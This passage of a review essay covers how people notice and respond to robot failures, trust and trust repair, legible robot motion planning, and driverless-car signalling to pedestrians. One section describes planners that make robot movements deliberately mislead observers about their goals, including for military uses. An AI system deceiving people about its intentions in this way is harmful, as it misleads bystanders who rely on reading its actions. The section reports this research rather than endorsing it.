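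But a fast update helps only if the correction works. In its letter to NHTSA, the district complained that five of the 19 incidents happened after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place (Transport Topics, *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*). Those five are weak evidence against the update, because some cars may not have received it until 17 November. Later incidents are stronger evidence. Education Week (2026) put the Austin total at 23 by late January and reported that violations continued after the recall.

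At least one of the later incidents involved a human mistake. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for an Austin school bus that was picking up children. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, adds that five ordinary passenger vehicles also passed the bus, including one that had been following the Waymo. So people can also make the same mistake one after another, without shared software.

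In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because of another fault across its fleet. The software might let the vehicles enter a closed motorway construction zone and continue at speed. NHTSA (2026) noted that a permanent remedy was still in development.

It is still unclear whether the school-bus update worked. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents it knew of had occurred after the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The regulator must be counting incidents beyond the 23 in Austin, since 19 of those occurred before 20 November 2025. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited. To tell whether Waymo's cars break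 this law more often than people do, we would also need to know how many stopped buses each group encountered.

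## How do people respond when a robot makes a mistake?

Someone standing beside a robot that has just dropped a tray or swung round towards them has a few seconds to notice that something is wrong, guess why, and decide whether to do anything about it. They probably know little about the machine. The regulators investigating Waymo's school-bus violations, by contrast, have had months to study them.

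### Noticing, guessing and deciding

Honig and Oron-Gilad (2018), in *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 52 studies of how people deal with robot failures and built a model of the steps involved, in which a person must complete each step to reach the next. They adapted it from an older model of how people respond to warnings, because a robot's odd behaviour is a kind of warning, even if nobody designed it as one.

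Suppose a household robot's motors stop working and a light comes on. The owner may miss the light because a friend has just walked in. If the owner sees it, they have to pay attention long enough to understand it, using what they already believe about the robot. Many of those beliefs may be wrong, since people form beliefs about how a machine works from their own experience, even with little evidence. The owner then has to care enough to act and choose what to do, even if that is only calling a technician.

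Choosing takes longer when there are more options. Under the Hick-Hyman law, a well-established result about reaction times, the time to respond is roughly

*RT* = *a* + *b* log₂ *n*,

where *n* is the number of equally likely options and *a* and *b* are constants measured in experiments. If *b* is 0.15 seconds, going from two options to eight adds 0.3 seconds. But the law describes people who already know their options. Someone who has never seen the robot before must first find out whether it has an off switch, which can take far longer. Honig and Oron-Gilad point out that people in this position often settle for the first response that seems good enough. For the staff in Cupertino, that may have been to grab the robot.

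Even trained roboticists often can't tell the cause of a failure from its symptoms, according to research that Honig and Oron-Gilad cite. People may also see a motive or a malfunction depending on which part of the robot goes wrong. In one experiment they review, people played rock-paper-scissors with a humanoid robot that researchers had programmed to cheat sometimes. When it announced a different throw from the one its hand had made, players were often confused and thought it had malfunctioned. When it changed its hand position instead, they thought it was cheating deliberately, and some got angry.

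When several people are present, they also have to work out who should act. In another experiment in the review, all 38 participants were willing to help a robot that kept malfunctioning. The person who had given it the last command was most likely to step in, followed by whoever was nearest. At a public show, nobody in the audience has given the robot a command, and the person nearest to it may be a child.

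Honig and Oron-Gilad wanted to help people with no training, but found little research on them. Only 16 of the 52 studies they reviewed recruited people with little experience of robots, and 30 didn't report participants' experience. None focused on people over 75. Nearly all the studies dealt with technical failures and none with users' mistakes, so nobody had tested an "undo" command for robots. There was also little research on how a robot should tell people that something had gone wrong.

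### Noughts and crosses with Epi

*Helping or watching it happen* (Stedtler, Harrison and Fantasia, 2026) shows these few seconds in detail. The researchers filmed 17 people aged 20 to 34 playing noughts and crosses against Epi, a humanoid research robot. Each side claimed squares by placing coloured balls on a grid. A hidden operator chose Epi's movements from a recorded set, and a second researcher behind a curtain pushed out the balls for Epi to pick up. The players learned only afterwards that Epi was remote-controlled.

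Epi had no sensors in its hands, so it could not detect whether it was holding a ball. When it failed to pick one up, it still moved its empty hand to the grid and opened it over the chosen square. For two-thirds of the players, the researchers also made Epi pause for 4 or 10 seconds before placing some of its balls, in about 30% of the game.

During a pause, Epi's hand hovered above the grid. People who do this are usually choosing a square, so a player could easily think Epi was too. Its head also tended to point down at the board, as a thinking player's would, although this was mostly a by-product of how its body moved. Sometimes Epi dropped the ball during a pause and kept hovering. It then seemed much less plausible that Epi was thinking, because a thinking player would have noticed the ball fall. Stedtler and colleagues expected people to recognise the 10-second pauses as errors more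 often than the 4-second ones. However, their analysis focuses on the unplanned failures, so it doesn't show how many players mistook a pause for thought.

The study describes what the players did in 26 selected clips, each 15 to 30 seconds long. In one, the robot, Epi, misses a ball and a woman starts to reach for it, then stops with her hand in the air because the researcher's hand has appeared from behind the curtain. When Epi misses again, she sits still. Eventually, still looking at Epi, she asks the researcher, "should I help him?" She seems less worried about how to move the ball than about whether she is supposed to.

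Other players helped without asking, though most were careful about it. One waited until Epi's hand had moved away before nudging a ball into its square. Another leaned forward and back several times before pulling a ball out from under the robot's hand without touching the hand. A third rolled a dropped ball along beneath the moving hand. One man only watched, sitting very still with a tense face.

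One woman didn't help when Epi opened its empty hand over a square. Instead, she placed her own ball to block the line Epi could have completed next if its ball had been there. She had correctly worked out the intended move from the gesture and responded as if it had succeeded. So a failed movement can still show people a robot's goal, at least in a game with nine squares and simple rules.

These clips can't show how often people help robots, because the researchers picked them for being interesting. Nobody interviewed the players, so descriptions such as "empathy" and "discomfort" are the researchers' interpretations. The researchers acknowledge that their own backgrounds influenced what they saw. The players were in a laboratory, where they could hardly walk away, and had seen a researcher fix things. Their belief that Epi was autonomous may also have mattered. In a study that Honig and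 Oron-Gilad describe, people were nearly 50% quicker to help a robot when they thought it was acting by itself than when they thought a person was controlling it.

### Following a robot through smoke

Epi's players had little to lose by trusting it. *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, a 2016 Georgia Tech paper by Paul Robinette, Alan Wagner and colleagues, reports an experiment on what people do when trusting a faulty robot could be dangerous. In the experiment, 42 volunteers, mostly students, followed a machine labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. They did not know the purpose of the experiment or that a hidden researcher was controlling the robot. The robot led some of them into the wrong room first, where it circled twice. For several others it stopped moving, and an experimenter told them it had broken down.

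While the volunteers were in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. People who opened the door saw the robot lit up in red, with white arms pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. The door they had entered through was marked with exit signs.

All 26 people in the main experiment went the way the robot pointed, although half of them had seen it make a mistake minutes earlier. Another 16 people took part in smaller tests of different failures. Robinette told R&D World that 37 of the 42 volunteers followed the robot's directions, two waited with it for further instructions, and three left by the marked exit, so the five who did not follow it must all have been in the smaller tests. The researchers found that only mistakes during the emergency itself discouraged people from following the robot.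 Even then, some headed for a dark room blocked by furniture because the robot was pointing there.

Wagner concluded that people think robots "know more about the world than they really do". The researchers also suggested that people under time pressure came to see the robot as an authority figure. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations the researchers considered. The volunteers may have realised that they were in no danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought they had to follow it to finish the experiment.

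People also had sensible reasons to follow the robot. The smoke was in the hallway they had entered through, so the familiar door may not have looked safer. A robot that takes a wrong turn on the way to a conference room could still have the correct emergency exits stored in its software. The sample was also small. Even if all 13 people who had seen the robot fail then followed it, the true share who would do so could be as low as about 75%.

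The same group had got a very different result without a realistic emergency. In *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette and Wagner (2015) reported a significant loss of trust after a robot failed just once in a navigation task. Georgia Tech contrasts the fire experiment with simulations like this one, in which people did not trust a robot that had already made mistakes. But the use of a simulation can't be the only reason for the difference, since Wagner (2024), in *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, reports too much trust in simulations and virtual reality as well. In another simulated evacuation, described in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) found that people were more likely to follow a robot if it explained its directions, even when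 a crowd was going elsewhere, which would make a robot with the wrong directions more dangerous.

### Apologies, denials and promises

If people lose trust in a robot, its designers may want to win it back. Esterwood and Robert (2021) define trust repair as someone's efforts to regain trust they have lost. The robot might apologise, deny fault, explain what happened or promise to do better.

The timing of a robot's apology or promise seems to matter. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2016), in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, tested 319 people in a simulated office evacuation with a robot that had already made a mistake. Apologies and promises did little good immediately after the mistake, but they worked when the person next had to decide whether to trust the robot. A passer-by in the street may never face that second decision, so the finding is more useful for a robot that works with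 the same people every day.

Repeated mistakes are harder to repair. Esterwood and Robert had 240 people work with a robot that made three mistakes and used one of the four strategies after each. According to the University of Michigan, none of the strategies had fully restored the robot's trustworthiness by the end. Robert said this supported the adage "three strikes and you're out". But full restoration is a strict test. If trust started at 100 points, and each mistake lowered it by 30 and each apology raised it by 20, it would end at 70 even though every apology restored two-thirds of the trust just lost.

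It is unclear how much an apology helps, even after one mistake. In a review of earlier work in *Having The Right Attitude*, Esterwood and Robert (2022) counted three studies in which apologies repaired trust and three in which they did not. People's existing attitudes to robots may partly explain these mixed results. An abstract archived by CPS-VO, an online research network, describes an experiment in which 100 people saw a robot make three mistakes. Their attitudes affected how well all four strategies for repairing trust worked, especially promises.

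People's response may also depend on whether a failure looks like incompetence or dishonesty. Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019) note that this distinction affects how well people can restore trust with each other. A robot that drops a ball has shown only that it is clumsy. If onlookers think it broke a promise or cheated, as the rock-paper-scissors players thought, an apology for clumsiness may not address their concern.

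People sometimes respond better when a robot carries on after a mistake without comment. Honig and Oron-Gilad describe a comparison in which a robot that apologised and moved on scored lowest for likeability and intelligence. One that tried to solve the problem with the person's help scored higher, but one that ignored its failure often scored at least as high. In another experiment, people found the robot less friendly and less competent when it blamed them, even though they probably knew the mistake was their own.

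How people respond to a mistake also depends on what they expected of the robot. In one study, people thought a robot that chatted was more capable than one that spoke only as much as its task required. After an error, they thought the chatty robot was less capable than the other. Its skilful conversation had raised their expectations, as a robot's skilful dancing might.

### Why people can like a robot they don't trust

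Small mistakes can make a robot more likeable. According to Honig and Oron-Gilad's review, Mirnig and colleagues (2017) found that people liked a faulty robot better than one that worked perfectly, and did not rate it as less intelligent. The review also lists this experiment, apparently by mistake, among those in which failures made robots less likeable. In a different experiment, people competed against a robot in memory and reasoning tasks. When the robot was faulty, they rated it lower and performed worse, but enjoyed themselves more.

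People often smile or laugh when a robot unexpectedly fails, and a harmless mistake can be the most entertaining part of a rather dull task. Honig and Oron-Gilad warn that these errors were not critical and that the participants had little at stake. An injury like that of the girl in Hubei who lost four teeth is unlikely to amuse people or make them like the robot more.

People like a robot when they enjoy its company and trust it when they expect it to get something right. Whether they obey it depends on what alternatives they have. In one experiment, people considered a home-care robot less reliable and trustworthy when it behaved erratically, but they were just as willing to carry out its requests, even unusual ones.

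People can lose trust in a robot and still obey it. Suppose someone in a smoky building thinks there is a probability *p* that the robot's route is safe and a probability *q* that their own is. If nothing else matters to them, they follow the robot whenever *p* > *q*. A mistake on the way to the conference room might lower *p* from 0.9 to 0.6. If *q* is 0.5, the person still follows the robot, so a questionnaire would record the loss of trust but an observer in the hallway would see no change. If the robot then points at a dark room full of furniture and *p* drops to 0.4, they leave by their own route. This would fit what happened in the fire experiment, though the numbers are invented and politeness could have had the same effect.

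### From the laboratory to the street

Most of this evidence comes from settings unlike a street or a public show. In Honig and Oron-Gilad's review, 86% of the experiments took place indoors with one person at a time, and only one study looked at failures outdoors. The most commonly used robot was NAO, a humanoid about 58 centimetres tall, which is a third of the height of the H1 that seemed to lunge at a festival crowd.

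Tisserand, Stephenson and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unraveling the thread* that laboratory participants may also persist through a robot's failures because they want to meet the experimenter's expectations. The researchers instead recorded visitors to a university library talking to a Pepper robot, which the visitors were free to ignore. When the robot offered to help, people often hesitated because they did not know what it was for. One visitor said yes but couldn't tell a companion what the question would be, and another ordered a coffee. People who don't know what a robot is supposed to do will find it hard to tell when it has made a mistake.

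People may also disagree about what counts as a robot's mistake. In *Expecting, understanding, relating, and interacting*, Tewari and Lindgren (2022) showed 20 adults recordings of conversations in which a robot and a person misunderstood each other. The older and middle-aged viewers cared most about empathy and social norms, while the younger ones cared most about practical matters such as the robot's gaze and how quickly it responded.

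Some of the behaviour seen in laboratories could be dangerous around a stronger machine. Reaching under Epi's moving hand to rescue a ball was harmless, but doing the same with an industrial arm could break a person's fingers. The players who hesitated would be safer around such an arm than those who helped. People may also stand too close to a performing robot because they trust it, though the audience in Xinjiang could equally have assumed the organisers had checked the distance.

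Researchers can't let a powerful robot hit people to see how they respond, so evidence about the most serious failures has to come from real incidents. Reports of those incidents rarely record when anyone noticed the danger. For example, nobody seems to have published how long the staff in Xinjiang took to react to the kick.

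## Can a robot's movements be made easier to read?

The player who read Epi's intended move from its empty hand had only a few squares to consider. It is harder to tell which of two neighbouring bottles a robot arm is reaching for, because most of the movement could be the same for either. Engineers can help by planning a path that makes the goal clear early.

### Expected or informative

In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (2013), Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa distinguished predictable motion from legible motion, which roboticists had often treated as the same. Motion is predictable if it matches what observers expect once they know the goal, and legible if it lets observers who don't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently.

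In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) compare robot motion to handwriting. Friends who opened someone's diary would expect the usual scrawl, which is predictable but may be hard to read. Careful lettering would be legible but unexpected.

Predictable motion is also legible when only one goal could explain it. A robot arm that moves straight towards the only cup on a table leaves little doubt about what it is reaching for. When two cups stand close together, people still expect a straight reach, but they can't tell which cup the arm is reaching for until late in the movement.

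### From a path to a goal

The mathematics starts from a finding in psychology that people expect others to pursue their goals efficiently. A cost, *C*, measures how inefficient a path is. It might be the length of the path or include a penalty for passing close to obstacles. The most predictable path to a goal has the lowest cost.

A planner also needs to estimate what an observer will infer from an unfinished movement. Suppose the robot has moved from its start, *S*, to a point *Q*. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is heading for a goal *G* is proportional to the probability that a robot heading for *G* would begin this way, multiplied by the prior P(*G*), the probability the observer gave to *G* beforehand.

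Dragan and Srinivasa assume that observers consider costlier paths exponentially less likely, so they give each path a weight of exp(−*C*). They add up the weights of all paths to *G* that begin with the observed movement, and divide by the weights of all paths from *S* to *G*. Since there are infinitely many paths, they approximate each sum using only the cheapest one. This gives

P(*G* | *S*→*Q*) ∝ P(*G*) × exp(−*C*(*S*→*Q*) − *V*\_G(*Q*)) / exp(−*V*\_G(*S*)).

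*C*(*S*→*Q*) is the cost so far, *V*\_G(*Q*) is the lowest possible cost of getting from *Q* to *G*, and *V*\_G(*S*) is the lowest possible cost of getting from the start to *G*. The fraction equals 1 if the robot has taken the lowest-cost route towards *G* so far, and any detour makes it smaller. Dividing each goal's result by the total for all the goals turns the results into probabilities.

Legibility is the average probability of the robot's real goal, *R*, over the whole movement:

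legibility = ∫₀ᵀ P(*R* | *S*→ξ(*t*)) (*T* − *t*) d*t* / ∫₀ᵀ (*T* − *t*) d*t*.

Here ξ(*t*) is the robot's position at time *t*, and *T* is the duration of the movement. The weight *T* − *t* is largest at the start, when a clue to the robot's goal is most useful, and falls to zero at the end, when the goal is obvious.

### A hand between two cups

Suppose a robot's hand starts at (0, 0) and there are cups at (3, 4) and (−3, 4), each five units away. The robot is reaching for the cup on the right. Shorter paths count as better, and an observer initially thinks either cup is equally likely to be the target. The table compares a hand that goes straight to the cup with one that first moves 1.25 units sideways.

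| | Straight to the cup | Sideways first |
|---|---|---|
| Position after 1.25 units | (0.75, 1) | (1.25, 0) |
| Shortest distance left to the right cup | 3.75 | 4.37 |
| Shortest distance left to the left cup | 4.80 | 5.84 |
| Fraction for the right cup | 1.000 | 0.540 |
| Fraction for the left cup | 0.349 | 0.124 |
| Probability of the right cup | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Length of the whole path | 5 | 5.62 |
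| Legibility of the whole path, at constant speed | 0.77 | 0.82 |

Moving sideways is an inefficient way to reach either cup, but it is much less efficient for reaching the left cup. The observer therefore becomes more confident that the robot is reaching for the cup on the right, and the robot travels about 12% further.

Dragan and Srinivasa's planner starts with the most predictable path and repeatedly adjusts it to make it more legible. This bends the path away from the wrong goal, an exaggeration they did not program in. Animators also exaggerate movements to make them easier to read. Exaggeration doesn't help when a robot is moving towards the middle of three objects in a row, because any detour points towards one of the others, so the straight path is the most legible.

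### Tests with human observers

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to test whether viewers judge movements as the formula predicts. Their films showed a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a person with their head out of frame moving towards one of two neighbouring objects, along either a direct path or an exaggerated one.

Some participants drew the path they expected and then rated how well the film matched it. Direct paths scored an average of 0.8 points higher than exaggerated ones on a seven-point scale. Other participants stopped the film as soon as they thought they knew the goal, earning more points for earlier correct answers and none for wrong ones. They averaged 6.75 points for exaggerated paths and 5.73 for direct ones. Random guessing would have earned about 2.5.

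Both differences were statistically significant but small, each explaining about 2% of the variation in scores. One reason may be that the paths were similar. HERB's exaggerated path had a legibility of 0.67 by the researchers' formula, compared with 0.63 for its direct path.

HERB's results also contradicted part of the theory, because people found its exaggerated path at least as predictable as the direct one. The researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach for the object, and each gave a different reason for their answer. One thought HERB's hand was so big that it would knock over the other object unless it reached from the side. Another expected HERB to move one joint at a time, and a third thought it would grasp the bottle from above. A planner that minimises path length can't match all of these expectations.

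Dragan's doctoral thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, describes an experiment in which people shared a physical task with a robot. They worked together more effectively and smoothly when the robot's motion was legible than when it was merely predictable. Predictable motion was in turn better than functional motion, which only has to reach the goal without a collision. The improvement from functional to predictable motion was larger than that from predictable to legible, so a robot that simply avoids strange detours may already provide much of the benefit.

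### When the detour is too large

The formula only compares the possible goals with each other, so it leaves out the possibility that the robot has none of them. If the hand in the example moved ten units to the right, the probability of the right cup would rise to 0.996. But the whole path would be 18 units long, and the fraction for the right cup would be only about two in a million. A person watching would probably start to wonder whether the robot was broken.

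Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, therefore limit how much the planner can exaggerate a path. To set this limit, they compared seven paths of a dot, from the direct one to one with a limit of 320, and analysed answers from 297 people. Legibility increased until the limit reached 40 and then levelled off. The researchers had expected it to fall after that, but many people who saw the most exaggerated paths had answered almost immediately, before the movement became strange.

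In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a path. They were more confident about the robot's goal, and more often right, when the limit on exaggeration was 40 than with either the direct path or a limit of 320. At 320, they were much more likely to think the robot was heading for neither goal. Too much exaggeration can therefore make a working robot appear to be malfunctioning.

The number 40 applies only to that scene and measure of cost. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest a lower limit for human figures, because people have firm expectations of how humans move and lose confidence when a person moves even slightly oddly.

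### Where the observer stands

A swing to the right is obvious to someone facing the robot but hard to see from beside it. In *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa account for this with a planner that projects the path and the goals onto a flat picture of what the observer sees, then scores the path in that picture. When one bottle is further from the observer and so appears higher up, the planner raises the arm instead of swinging it sideways. If a box hides part of the path, the planner keeps the path straight where the box hides it and exaggerates the movement only where the observer can see it.

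In a test with 196 usable responses, people identified a moving dot's goal better when its path was designed for their side view than when it was planned without considering their viewpoint. But after rising to indicate the far goal, the dot had to come down to reach it, and several people thought it was changing goals.

The researchers also tested a simulated arm, with 278 usable responses. People guessed the arm's goal correctly only 20% of the time when its path was planned without regard to their viewpoint, compared with 44% when the viewpoint was taken into account. Random guesses between the two bottles would be right half the time, so the first path apparently misled people, and even the second did not make the goal clear. Nikolaidis and colleagues concluded that moving the arm differently may not be enough from some viewpoints, and suggested moving the robot's head and torso as well.

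A restaurant robot has observers on all sides. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which customers try to predict whether a robot is bringing food to their table. Keeping the robot legible to several people with different, overlapping views proved difficult. Faria and colleagues, as cited in *Through the Clutter* (2024), propose choosing the movement that is best for the whole group. This compromise could still leave some people with a poor view of the movement that indicates where the robot is going.

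### When exaggeration backfires

People may not exaggerate their own movements much. Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues (2018), in *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions*, asked 14 people to reach for one of two bottles standing five centimetres apart. When told to make their choice as clear as possible through movement alone, they took about 750 milliseconds instead of 650. They also opened their hand fully earlier in the reach, and many changed their grip, for example by taking the further bottle from above. Noticeable detours were rare and occurred only when one bottle partly blocked the other.

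The researchers gave these features to a simulated robot arm and showed 30 people 96 clips of it reaching for an object. The score was the share of the clip that people watched before guessing correctly, or 1 if they guessed wrong, so lower was better. The average was 0.533 with none of the features and 0.629 with exaggeration alone, so exaggeration on its own made the robot harder to read. Combining all four features, including exaggeration, gave the best score, 0.444. A slower movement with a different grip did almost as well, at 0.460. The score somewhat favours slow movements, because someone who decides in the same number of seconds has watched a smaller share of a longer clip.

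Kebüde and colleagues suggest that their exaggeration failed because people saw it from one angle on a flat screen and because the arm always moved away from the other object in the same horizontal direction. If so, the result fits the findings on viewpoint. The experiment also does not directly test Dragan and Srinivasa's planner, because the detours were copied from one person's movements rather than chosen to maximise legibility.

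Other evidence also counts against exaggerated curves. Kebüde and colleagues describe one study in which straight movements conveyed intent better than curved ones. They also cite a 2016 experiment by Bodden and colleagues, in which simpler movements could be as expressive as legible ones, depending on how human-like the robot was. An engineer therefore can't assume an exaggerated curve will help without testing it on the robot in question, viewed from where people will stand.

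### Which side will it pass on?

A robot's movements sometimes need to communicate something other than its destination. Someone who meets a robot in a corridor can see that it is going to the other end, but needs to know which side it will pass on. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) had 45 people walk up and down a two-metre-wide corridor while a robot came towards them. Each person encountered the robot running five versions of its planning software.

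For each encounter, the researchers measured how long before the closest approach the robot and the person were on course to keep their centres at least 80 centimetres apart. Participants also rated the robot's competence on a nine-point scale.

| What the robot's movement showed | Settled before closest approach | Competence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.28 s | 5.05 |
| Its destination | 0.08 s | 4.62 |
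| A passing side fixed at random | 1.22 s | 5.05 |
| A passing side adapted to the person | 1.16 s | 5.66 |
| The side on which they already seemed to be passing | 1.63 s | 5.75 |

Showing the robot's destination did not help, because the direct route along a corridor already shows it most clearly. Showing which side the robot would pass on settled encounters about a second earlier. The two adaptive versions earned the highest ratings, but they also did more of the avoiding, so people may have liked them for getting out of the way. The version that picked a side at random is a better test of signalling alone. It settled encounters earlier, but people thought it was no more competent than the robot that signalled nothing.

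None of the versions made people significantly more likely to say they could quickly tell where the robot was heading. The researchers added the timing measure afterwards, in an exploratory analysis. The robot moved at 0.33 metres a second, slower than its human partners, and a faster one would give people less time to respond.

People in real corridors are often looking at their phones. Goyal and colleagues represent inattention by dividing the costs in the formula by a number, λ, that is larger for more distracted observers. With λ = 5, the sideways movement in the cup example would raise the probability of the right cup to only 0.57, instead of 0.81. In a second experiment, another 45 people listened to recordings and answered questions on a phone as they walked. The adaptive versions still settled encounters roughly 1 to 1.5 seconds earlier than the version without signals. Ratings of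 the robots no longer differed significantly, so people seem to have responded to the movement without forming a clear opinion of it.

### Walking robots and learned policies

Legged robots can also use posture. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) showed 210 people online clips of Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. For each clip, people predicted the robot's next action from six options. When Spot gave no signal, they were right about 14% of the time, roughly the rate expected from guessing.

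This rose to 44% when Spot signalled with its body, for example by leaning into a turn or crouching to let someone pass. Yet people's average confidence that they were right fell from about 4.7 to 4.2 out of 7, and they did not trust the robot significantly more. The researchers had not optimised these movements for legibility, so better ones may be possible. Written and spoken messages were much clearer.

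Learned policies need a different method, because they have no explicit formula for scoring paths that an engineer could adjust. For *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025), Shi, Grislain and colleagues generated many curved paths towards one of two blocks and scored their legibility. They trained a neural network to produce a path with whatever score a user requests, where −1 is the most ambiguous, 0 the most predictable and 1 the most legible. A second network turns the path into commands for the robot arm. In simulation, the arm reached its target every time at the most legible setting, and measured legibility rose steadily with the requested score. However, the study had no human participants, and the team evaluated the system with a formula closely related to the one used to train it.

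A robot should also exaggerate its movements only when its goal would otherwise be unclear. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) criticises an earlier system, Legibility Diffuser, for ignoring how ambiguous the robot's surroundings are. If there is only one block on the table, taking an exaggerated path to it wastes time and could confuse people.

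Legible motion can also be used when a person and a robot share control of a robotic arm and the robot has to infer the person's goal. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) proposes movements that show the inferred goal, which could help the person notice when it is wrong.

### Misleading movements

The same mathematics can produce movements that mislead people, if the planner maximises the probability of a wrong goal instead of the actual one. In the example, a hand on its way to the right-hand cup could begin by moving 1.25 units to the left, and an observer would then give the left-hand cup a probability of 0.81. The whole path would be about 7.09 units long, so deceiving the observer takes a longer detour than informing them.

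The robot could also keep the observer uncertain about its goal. If the hand moves straight up between the cups, both remain equally likely targets until it turns. Going to (0, 4) and then right to the cup would take seven units. According to Yammanuru and colleagues, earlier work by Dragan and others described both strategies and a third, in which the robot repeatedly switches its apparent goal.

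Yammanuru and colleagues' planner can make a robot's movements inform some observers while misleading others, and they see uses for such movements in games and military operations. The planner represents each observer by the area they can see and a number from −1 to 1, which is negative for someone the robot should mislead. The robot may stay out of a hostile observer's sight, or remain visible and head for a decoy. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) notes that Kulkarni and colleagues had already considered cooperative and hostile observers together in 2020.

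A bystander can't tell from a robot's movement alone whether it is meant to mislead them. A path up the middle looks the same whether the planner generated it to hide the goal or to avoid an obstacle on the direct route.

### What the observer has to know

The formula works only if the observer knows which goals are possible. That is easy when a robot is reaching for one of two cups on a table, but a diner watching the dancing robot in Cupertino did not know the possible goals. Exaggerating the arm's path to its next scripted position would not have shown the diner whether the arm would hit the table.

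As with human reaches, prior expectations can outweigh the evidence from a robot's movement. If someone initially considers the left cup nine times as likely as the right one, the sideways movement raises the probability of the right cup to only about 0.33.

The planner also has to use roughly the same cost function the observer has in mind, which is difficult, as HERB's observers showed. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest learning the cost function from people's demonstrations or letting people become familiar with the robot, though a passer-by has no time to do either. Their early results suggest that familiarity helps, but much less when the robot moves in ways that seem unnatural.

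Even a perfectly legible plan helps an observer only while the robot follows it. Suppose the hand is heading for the left cup when a faulty joint sensor makes it drift 1.25 units to the right. The observer sees the same movement as in the example and gives the right cup a probability of 0.81. Someone who knows that this robot exaggerates on purpose has even more reason to expect the right cup. The cost limit doesn't prevent this mistake, because it restricts the path the planner chooses, not how the arm actually moves.

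## Do lights, sounds and spoken explanations help?

Designers can add signals that a robot doesn't need for its task, such as a lamp, a sound, a written message or a spoken sentence. Driverless cars are the best-studied case. Many people assume that pedestrians need a cue from the driver, and that a driverless car should have a display to replace it.

### Can pedestrians see the driver?

Road-safety advice in the United States tells pedestrians to make eye contact with drivers. To test whether pedestrians can do this, AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues (2019), in *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers*, photographed a car from six distances between 5 and 30 metres in nine lighting conditions, including shade, glare and night. The driver looked ahead, looked towards the camera or was absent. In one online experiment, 180 people said whether they could see a driver, and in another, 180 said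 whether they could see where the driver was looking.

People answered "I can't see" 71% of the time when asked about the driver and 87% when asked about the driver's eyes. At 25 metres, about 90% of answers were that they couldn't tell whether anyone was driving. For the eyes, 60% of answers were "I can't see" even at 5 metres, rising to 91% at 15 metres. When people said they could see where the driver was looking, they were right only 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

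Before the experiment, 79% of participants said that pedestrians can see through a windscreen and make eye contact with the driver, and 53% still thought so afterwards. AlAdawy and colleagues suggest that when a car slows down after a pedestrian looks at its windscreen, the pedestrian invents the explanation that the driver noticed the look.

The researchers also argue that eye contact comes too late to matter. A car at 20 miles an hour covers 30 metres in 3.3 seconds, which is less time than pedestrians want for crossing, so they must decide before they can see the driver. But this calculation assumes the car keeps its speed. If it slows down, a hesitant pedestrian has time to look for the driver's face at close range. A face may also be easier to see in the street than in a photograph on a computer screen.

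Eye contact seems to reassure people who can see it. In an online experiment reported in *The effect of drivers' eye contact on pedestrians' perceived safety* (2022), people watched videos of an approaching car and held down a key whenever they felt safe to cross. They felt safe more often when the driver made eye contact.

Pedestrians can also influence drivers through eye contact. AlAdawy and colleagues cite a field experiment in which more drivers stopped for a pedestrian who looked them in the eye than for one who looked above their heads. A driverless car won't respond to a pedestrian's gaze unless its engineers have programmed it to.

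### How often do road users signal?

*Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic* (Lee, Madigan and colleagues, 2021) reports on 701 encounters between pedestrians and vehicles, observed at six places in Leeds, Munich and Athens. At every site, drivers rarely used the horn, flashed their headlights or waved, and pedestrians rarely made hand gestures. Pedestrians who answered questions after crossing said they relied more on what the vehicle did than on signals from its driver.

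A rare signal can still be important if people use it mainly when movement has failed to settle who goes first. Lee and Domeyer's *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions*, which introduces 15 papers on how people and automated vehicles share the road, offers some evidence for this. Those papers suggest that road users rely on movement at first and signal more as they get closer to each other.

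### A car with an empty driver's seat

In *Ghost Driver*, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) tested what people do when a car seems to have no driver. They hid the driver in a car-seat costume with a see-through panel over the face. The car had fake sensors and stickers reading "Stanford Autonomous Car". It drove up to a crossing and round a traffic circle on the Stanford campus while cameras filmed 67 people who encountered it. Of the 30 who agreed to an interview, 24 had noticed that the car seemed to have no driver and 26 thought it was driving itself.

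Only two of the 67 pedestrians clearly avoided walking in front of the car. Both met it on the second day, when the researchers had told the driver to approach faster, stop later and briefly start again just as someone was about to cross. One pedestrian recalled that "it intended to start, so I stopped and waited." People managed without seeing a driver while the car behaved normally, but they slowed down and looked inside for one when it moved in this confusing way.

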